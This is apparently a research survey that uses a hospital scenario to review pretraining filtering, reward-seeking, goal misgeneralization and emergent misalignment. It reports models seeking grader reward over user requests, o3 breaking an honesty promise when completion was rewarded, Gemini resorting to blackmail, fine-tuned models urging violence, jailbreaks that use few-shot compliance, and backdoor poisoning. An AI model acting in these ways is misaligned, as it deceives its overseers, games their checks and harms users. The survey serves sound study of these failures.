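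The researchers also found a limitation that the same explanation implies. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' internal states could tell medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's, at least for the larger models, but they did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may be able to identify a question as belonging to the forget domain but not distinguish between parts of that domain.

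The hospital's emergency doctors may need to treat someone exposed to a nerve agent. If a filter removed everything about nerve agents, the developer could probably train the model to refuse the whole subject. Teaching it to refuse questions about making one while answering questions about treating exposure would be much harder. The refusal test used plain questions, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to someone trying to get round the refusal.

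### Does filtering suit facts better than tendencies?

O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction that could reconcile these results. They suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training data. They don't expect it to work well against propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request, because these don't require precise knowledge. A model can adopt a rude tone or agree to help with a crime after reading almost any broad collection of text.

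To test the second half of this idea, the researchers took two chat models that another team had trained, each with 1.7 billion weights. One had learned from ordinary web data and the other from data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They attacked both and had GPT-4o judge the replies to 250 harmful requests by whether each model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Perhaps a few examples can convey a tendency but not a whole field of science. Circuit breakers did protect these models.

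The results support the distinction, but they come from one pair of small models. The evidence about knowledge comes from the researchers' own larger models, which used a different filter, so the two sets of models differ in several ways. A cleaner test would remove dangerous facts from one copy of a dataset and toxic text from another, train a model on each, and run the same attacks on both.

Filtering can also change how a model tends to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), including O'Brien, trained models with 6.9 billion weights to test whether text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor system loyal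 to the model's own goals.

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. A third model, trained on all the AI text plus extra documents about AI systems behaving well, chose it 9% of the time. The extra documents made up about 1% of its training data, and many described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. On scenarios not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered one and 6% for the third.

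Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse than the third model because it had hardly seen an AI face such a choice. They also trained a model with extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. After the usual later training, it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did, much as the models trained on 4chan became easier to detoxify. The scenarios are a simple test, since choosing between two written options is very different from acting on one. Still, the study suggests that O'Brien's distinction is a matter of degree. Filtering can help with tendencies, but good examples may help more.

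### Can developers rewrite or label harmful text instead?

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to keep harmful material in a form that teaches a model how to treat it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite moderately harmful ones with an explanation of the risks or the history. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The opening of the new version omits the place and the year, so rewriting can also lose facts.

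They rewrote the most harmful pages as dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics involved. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models refused nearly every harmful request after ordinary safety training. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above:

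| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained on only the safest text did worse because it never learned how to respond to unsafe material. That may be right, but its training data was also less varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The later steps give stronger evidence because their gains are larger. Part of those gains probably comes from practice, since the refusal dialogues show the model the behaviour that the test measures.

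The tags worked much better in pretraining than when the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning, which left a success rate of about 30%. It is less clear whether the safety training made the model less helpful. The safety-trained model was no more likely to refuse harmless requests about sensitive subjects in one test, but elsewhere the paper mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

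Rewriting did badly in an experiment that closely resembles the hospital's problem. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented drugs and effects and trained very small models on text about them. Some statements described what a drug does, including its dangerous side effects, and others named a drug that produces a given effect. Only statements naming a drug that causes a chosen injury counted as harmful.

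Removing these statements did not remove the ability. A model that had read that drug B causes heart failure, and had seen how to look up drugs by their good effects, could often work out which drug to use to cause heart failure. The filtered model gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the researchers wrote the first word of its reply, and 43.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Rewriting the statements instead of removing them gave rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but a hospital could hardly use a model that had never read about side effects, and accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

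Li, Tang and colleagues got the best results by filtering out the harmful statements and inserting a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of the training text. The model learned to judge its own writing the same way and to stop after an unsafe verdict. The rates fell to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on safe questions was 75%. Because the researchers designed this artificial world so that reversing a fact would produce a harmful answer, the rates don't carry over to real drugs. But the method also reduced successful attacks on a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on real web text.

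Labelling may work better than rewriting here because it teaches the model to recognise a harmful answer, even one it reached by itself. Labelling protects mainly against people who use the model through its developer's service, because someone with the weights could let the model continue after it labels an answer "unsafe".

### What else does a filter remove?

A filter can also change how a model treats subjects that nobody meant to remove. OpenAI described one case in 2022, when it released DALL·E 2, which generates images from text. The company had used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of training images. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images because it considered adding data later easier than removing what a model has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rules.

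To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, and the filtered copy generated almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering may also have been biased. Either would cause the filter to remove more pictures of women.

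Every image had a caption, so the company could count words before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, which made "woman" about 9% rarer relative to "man". That seems too small to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives, so the filter may have removed more women from some settings than others, or the model may have amplified the imbalance.

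OpenAI corrected this by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining images count for more in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every category by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set

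weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI chose a weak classifier because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of images that had become too rare.

After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions, and the pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model. Reweighting only works for kinds of pictures that still have some examples left after filtering.

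For the next version, OpenAI loosened the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes weaker broad filters for sexual and violent images, with more specific ones for the worst kinds. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against women. OpenAI also used separate classifiers to check users' requests and the finished pictures, so safety didn't depend on the training data alone.

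A text filter could cause the same problem for the hospital. A filter for sexual content might remove pages about contraception or breast examinations, making the model worse at answering questions about women's health. The hospital could check for this by counting words related to these topics before and after filtering, which took OpenAI only a few minutes.

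## Does a narrow set of training situations make a model's goals more predictable?

A narrow set of training situations makes it harder to predict what a model will pursue in other situations, because many different goals would have earned the same reward in training. In experiments with simple game-playing agents, adding a small amount of the right variety greatly reduced this problem. But varied training may strengthen one goal that fits every training situation: pleasing whatever gives out the reward. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, and tests on one of OpenAI's models are consistent with it but aren't conclusive.

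Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, called the reward. Suppose the hospital uses it to train a model that picks a dose from a list, and every practice patient has failing kidneys. For all of these patients, the right dose happens to be the lowest one on the list. A model that aims for the right dose and a model that aims for the lowest dose then earn exactly the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other. The hospital would find out which it had when a patient with healthy kidneys needed a full dose of an antibiotic. The goal is underdetermined, meaning that the rewards fit more than one. (A goal here is just what the model's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the model represents it anywhere.)

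### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the enemies competently.

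The agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, so its training wasn't narrow in the ordinary sense. The varied layouts taught it to handle new obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

The researchers then trained a series of agents with random coin positions in a growing share of the levels. Randomizing the position in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to pursue the coin, and larger shares helped further. (The paper gives the failure rates only as a graph.) Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 in which an agent could run to the end and earn nothing. That is apparently enough to make the difference between the two goals matter.

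In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In a maze task, the agent needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent improved as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large. So a developer can't assume that a 2% share, or a fifth of the space, will be enough for another task.

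A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), tried a method that needs no extra rewards. Its agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, then kept learning in the test levels without reward information. The study reports that this agent generalised correctly. Unrewarded levels can show an agent that the coin and the end of the level are separate things, but not which of the two earned the reward. The method must therefore rely on some other assumption to choose between them, and that assumption may not suit every task.

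### Which goal does the agent learn?

When the rewards fit several goals, the outcome depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, with rewards that did not favour colour over shape. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line was in the way.

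A model can learn the wrong goal even when that goal fits the training rewards imperfectly. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests.

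Each of these failures appeared consistently when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. The agents' goals were quite predictable in that sense, but the researchers could confirm them only by testing the agents outside the training situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for more general rules by testing agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as one influence on how agents behave in those environments. Such a rule could help a developer guess an agent's goal in advance, though what is salient to a network may not be obvious to a person.

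Langosco and colleagues relate the problem to underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues described in 2020. The same training data can produce many different models that are equally accurate on familiar data but diverge under a distribution shift. The hospital can't determine which of these models it has from a good test score within the training distribution.

Researchers can also infer the wrong goal from an agent's internal estimates. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Anyone relying on the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall at the end. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it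 got there, because the actor had learned to keep moving right.

### Is a capable agent with the wrong goal worse than an incapable one?

A model that loses accuracy under a distribution shift makes mistakes, while an agent with the wrong goal may keep all its skills and use them badly. Langosco and colleagues consider the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can reach far worse outcomes than an incapable one, which can only cause accidents. Their definition of goal misgeneralization separates the two failures. It applies when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

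P(path | agent) > P(path | device)

An "agent" is anything that pursues a goal, and a "device" is anything that follows a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings. The inequality means that the path makes more sense as an attempt to reach a goal than as the result of a fixed rule. The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the wrong square, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from an agent. When the path wandered because the starting point had moved, the probability was 0.07.

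This distinction gives one argument for very narrow training. An agent needs varied practice to be capable in new situations. One that practised on only a few levels would tend to memorise sequences of moves and get stuck anywhere else, which is often the safer way to fail.

But the argument probably doesn't apply if the hospital's model starts as a broadly pretrained language model, because it would keep most of its general skills. It could then use those skills to carry out a goal that fits only patients with failing kidneys.

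### A goal that fits every training situation

Variety helped in CoinRun because it created situations in which running to the right earned nothing. It can't create such situations for the goal of earning reward, because achieving that goal means earning reward in any training situation.

If the hospital adds patients with healthy kidneys to its practice cases, a model that always picks the lowest dose loses reward. The grader, the system that scores the answers, compares each dose with an answer key. But a model that aims to give whatever answer the grader will accept still earns full reward, however varied the patients are. If the key contains an outdated dose, this model earns more than one that aims for the right dose.

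Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning a high reward doesn't by itself make a model reward-seeking, since a model can learn good answers without representing a grader.

They also collect evidence that it already occurs in language models. In one example, chosen because it was striking, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that a grader would reward even numbers. The model disregarded the user's request. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Reading a model's reasoning will therefore miss some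 cases.

### Why might variety strengthen reward-seeking?

An online essay called *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of how reward-seeking might spread. It divides a model's attempts at a task into two kinds, according to whether the model reasons about earning reward and acts on that reasoning. Three quantities determine which kind becomes more common:

- The skill gap is how much more reward the reward-seeking attempts earn.
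- Learnability is how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much practice in one environment, or type of training task, helps in another.

The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. If p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, the basic equation is:

rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × skill gap

When p is small, reward-seeking spreads slowly even if it earns more reward than the ordinary approach. Meanwhile, the model practices the ordinary approach almost all the time, so that approach improves and the difference in reward shrinks. With a single environment, the difference may disappear before reward-seeking has spread far.

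Variety changes this if reward-seeking transfers better than tricks that work in a single environment. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 practice attempts, a trick helps only in its own environment, and practice at reasoning about the grader in one environment counts a tenth as much in every other. With one environment, either approach could get up to 1,000 attempts of practice. With 50 environments of 20 attempts each, a local trick gets at most 20 attempts of practice, while reasoning about the grader could get the equivalent of 20 + 980/10 = 118.

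In the simulations for *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking eventually became dominant as the number of environments grew, even if it started out rare. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took. The result assumes that reward-seeking has an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as direct skills.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers report verifying the framework on several training pipelines, which supports its account of how traits spread. But the prediction about variety also depends on whether reward-seeking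 transfers better than competing strategies in large models.

A separate experiment supports the underlying idea that traits spread when they accompany reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, another tool from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait's average = selection + transmission

Selection changes a trait's average by favouring attempts with more of the trait, while transmission changes the trait itself as it passes from one generation to the next. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They tracked 15 internal features at the model's twelfth layer and trained only the layers after it. This kept the features of any given text fixed, so any shift in their averages had to come from selection. Over 20 training updates, a feature's initial correlation with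 reward was associated with the direction its average moved, though the size of the change differed between features. All the training was on one kind of task, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of variety.

Reward-seeking may not always benefit most from varied training. *Physics of RL* assumes that a model's ordinary skills don't help its reward-seeking attempts, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that the paper also ignores how hard each skill is to learn, and that arithmetic works across many environments without being reward-seeking. The same is true of carefully doing what the user asked. Variety should favour all such general strategies, so which one wins depends partly on the skill gap. Reasoning about the grader may offer little advantage if graders nearly always reward what the user wanted, but the advantage could be large if they share flaws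 that a model can exploit.

Goals other than reward could also spread this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are about as plausible as reward, or more so, and that training may favour a single goal that applies in all contexts because it gets reinforced more often.

### What happened during o3's training?

A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred a certain style of Python code and users who preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking was:

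gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that styles that were already very common or very rare didn't distort the result. They also repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of the users.

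To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please one of three targets: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct target each time.

They then tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. The gap changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

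In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
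|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its honesty seems to have depended on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded.

These results come from one model and apply to the tasks tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a project for a short course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

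The o3 comparison also doesn't test the prediction about variety. The later versions had more training, and the experiment didn't vary the range of tasks separately. The comparison shows that grader-following grew during that run, which fits the theory but could also happen in a long run on a narrow set of tasks.

### How could a researcher separate the two effects?

More varied training can remove accidental goals while strengthening reward-seeking. Adding more kinds of patient to the hospital's practice cases would penalise a model that always picked the lowest dose, or one that copied whatever the cancer ward usually prescribed. A model that aimed to please the grader would still score well, as would one with the intended goal if the grader was accurate. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that widening the training distribution, the usual remedy for a wrong goal, may fail against reward-seeking.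 Narrow training also uses a grader, so it doesn't rule out reward-seeking either, and may only make some simpler habit easier to learn.

An experiment would need to change the variety of tasks and the amount of training independently. A researcher could train copies of one model on 1, 10 and 100 kinds of task with the same total number of attempts, then repeat all three with ten times as many attempts. With one kind of task, some irrelevant cue, such as answer length, would always coincide with reward, but in most of the added tasks it would not.

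After training, the researcher would test how often each copy followed the cue when it pointed to a wrong answer, and measure each copy's gap in favour of the grader. If variety only removes accidental goals, cue-following should fall as the kinds of task increase, while the gap stays the same. If variety also strengthens reward-seeking, the gap should rise even though the number of attempts is fixed. If the amount of training matters rather than variety, the gap should rise only in the longer runs. Repeating the experiment with accurate graders and with graders that share a flaw would show how much the results depend on the skill gap.

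*Physics of RL* proposes a similar comparison between training on single environments and on groups of them. It suggests first fine-tuning the model to reason about reward some of the time, so that the effect can appear without the enormous amount of training leading models receive. The researcher could then check whether reward-seeking can take over from a weaker initial tendency when there are more environments. Small open models may need this fine-tuning, since the attempt with Olmo 3 found no effect to study.

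## Does fine-tuning on a narrow task change only that task?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. How often this happens depends heavily on the model, the data and the measurement method, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Training meant to make a model safer, by contrast, often generalizes too little. It can correct a fault in cases like those in the training data but leave it in others.

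If a hospital fine-tunes a general model on medication questions and some of the training answers are wrong, its pharmacists will expect some wrong doses. They probably won't think to check whether the model has also become worse at other tasks, such as replying to a distressed patient.

### What happened when models learned to write insecure code?

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers gave no warning of them. The model's responses on subjects unrelated to programming then included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment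 Is Alike*).

The original experiment also had two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

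The training answers in the teaching control were identical to the harmful ones, so learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intent made the difference. An assistant needs no bad motive to give a teacher the flawed code they asked for, but slipping a flaw into a stranger's program suggests that it means harm.

Later tests weakened the evidence from this control. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the teaching requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers to the reworded questions, so the result depends on the model. For GPT-4.1, at least, the innocent explanation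 seems to have limited the misalignment to a narrower set of prompts instead of preventing it.

Narrow datasets other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the insecure-code experiment with eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every dataset of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the datasets of correct answers did.

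An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a factual mistake alone didn't count. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for the hospital because a pharmacist checking the data would notice advice to never see a doctor, but might miss a plausible answer that gets one drug interaction wrong.

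### Why does the change spread?

Fine-tuning strengthens any change that makes the training answers more likely. A model trained on insecure code could fit the data by becoming more likely to write such code, or by becoming more like a careless or malicious character in general. Training was ambiguous in the same way for the game-playing agents that learned wrong goals. This ambiguity does not explain why training so often produces the broad change.

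In Wang and colleagues' account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Strengthening one of these personas makes wrong answers about cars more likely, along with everything else the persona tends to do.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide GPT-4o's internal state into 2.1 million features, and picked out 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered the model along each one. The feature with the strongest effect responds mainly to dialogue from morally questionable characters. Pushing the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and pushing the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Some reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

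Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering previously well-behaved models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

The steering experiments are good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, because changing the features directly changed the model's behaviour. But they don't explain why fine-tuning strengthens a whole persona when a smaller change would be enough. Turner, Soligo and colleagues argue that this happens because the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one.

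Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights, and also by training one very small addition to a single part of a model. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Such a small addition could hardly teach a model to be malicious from nothing, so most of what the behaviour needs was probably in the model before fine-tuning.

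Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers on one subject, and it too became broadly misaligned. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the model can't simply have picked up malice hidden in the wording of the training answers.

The narrow change may be harder to learn because the model has to learn both the bad behaviour and where it stops. A dataset of only insecure code contains no examples of where it stops. This explanation is compatible with the persona explanation, since an existing persona could make the broad change easy. But Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the rival accounts on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

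### How robust is the effect?

The most systematic comparison so far found large differences between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they compared the rate before and after fine-tuning:

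shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave discriminatory answers 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer after fine-tuning is bad.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions caused almost no shift. The highest and lowest results are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have come from incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on it.

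Averaged across the eight models, the rate of misaligned answers to eight questions from the original study was zero to two decimal places after fine-tuning on the insecure code, and 18% after fine-tuning on wrong financial advice. The insecure code had still shifted discrimination by 0.18, which the eight questions did not detect. These results come from one light round of fine-tuning per model and dataset, so they don't contradict the original finding about GPT-4o. But they show that a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one model will hold for another.

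Even for a single model, the misalignment rate depends on how researchers score the answers. They usually have another language model grade each answer and count those that score below a threshold as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different graders and slightly different thresholds, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material also produced misaligned answers. The rate was 5.9% after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of about 5% after fine-tuning on bad advice may therefore be due more to the data being strange than to it being harmful. The much higher rates in other experiments are harder to explain this way.

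Claims that the damage is easy to repair need similar care, because further fine-tuning can remove most of the broader misalignment without fully undoing the effects of the narrow training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model, previously trained on insecure code, on secure code. The misalignment almost disappeared within 35 training steps of four examples each. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

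Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, and about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further bad training could misalign the model again. They also did not find an abrupt internal change that Turner and colleagues had reported at the onset of misalignment.

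These critics object that small, irrelevant features of the data can change the apparent strength of emergent misalignment, so a single published rate is a poor basis for the hospital's decisions. None of them denies that it happens, and Rao and colleagues reproduced it themselves.

### Does removing the bad examples prevent it?

The obvious precaution is to check the fine-tuning data and remove whatever is wrong. Wang and colleagues measured how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment by mixing correct and incorrect answers in datasets of a fixed size. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, and when 75% of the code was insecure. If a hospital pays pharmacists to write its answers, the share that are wrong should be well below either figure.

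A lower share of bad data isn't necessarily safe. When 5% of the data was bad, the feature for questionable characters was already more active, even though the models still passed every test for misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such tests can miss serious misalignment. When they diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompts resembled the coding data, 22% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Further training on 10,000 good conversations reduced this kind of hidden misalignment but didn't quite eliminate it. The good data had mostly taught the models to behave well only in certain contexts.

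Filtering removes bad examples instead of diluting them. It can keep a model from learning specialised facts in pretraining, but it seems to work much less well for habits that a model picks up in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team first found that most of the safety-related traits of its Gemini models come from pretraining together with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind study by Engels and Nanda, then investigated why removing the examples that display a trait so often fails to remove the trait.

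The study followed three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario, and expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong. The researchers took the version that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, an open model. A larger Gemini model wrote the answers in one run, and models from other developers wrote them in others.

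The confusion about dates and the blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the other models' answers to the same prompts. The distress hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, so the choice of model doesn't explain every trait.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For the date confusion, they tried the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 that involved role-play. They kept Gemini's answers to everything else and did one of two things with the chosen prompts:

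| Treatment of the chosen prompts | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|
| Replace Gemini's answers with those used to train Olmo | Trait removed |
| Drop the prompts altogether | Almost none |

Dropping the prompts leaves the model without examples of how to respond to them, and it seems to generalise from Gemini's remaining answers instead. Those answers may contain milder signs of the trait that a filter doesn't catch, or together they may suggest a character that would have the trait. The study doesn't establish which. Replacing the answers works better because it gives the model examples of different behaviour in the same situation.

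Suppose the hospital uses a language model to draft its training answers, and the drafts tend to play down the risks of opioids. Deleting the questions about opioids might achieve little if the answers about sleeping pills and sedatives have the same reassuring tone. Asking pharmacists to rewrite the opioid answers would probably work better. The study is informal and covers a single family of models, and its blackmail result is less certain than the other because Olmo rarely identified the opportunity for blackmail. But the comparison between replacing and dropping is fair, since the researchers applied both treatments to the same prompts.

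Adding clean data can make bad data more harmful. In experiments on small models, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found poisoned datasets that had little effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples. A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples alone give a model no reason to connect the behaviour with the cue, while clean examples of the same task without the cue supply the contrast.

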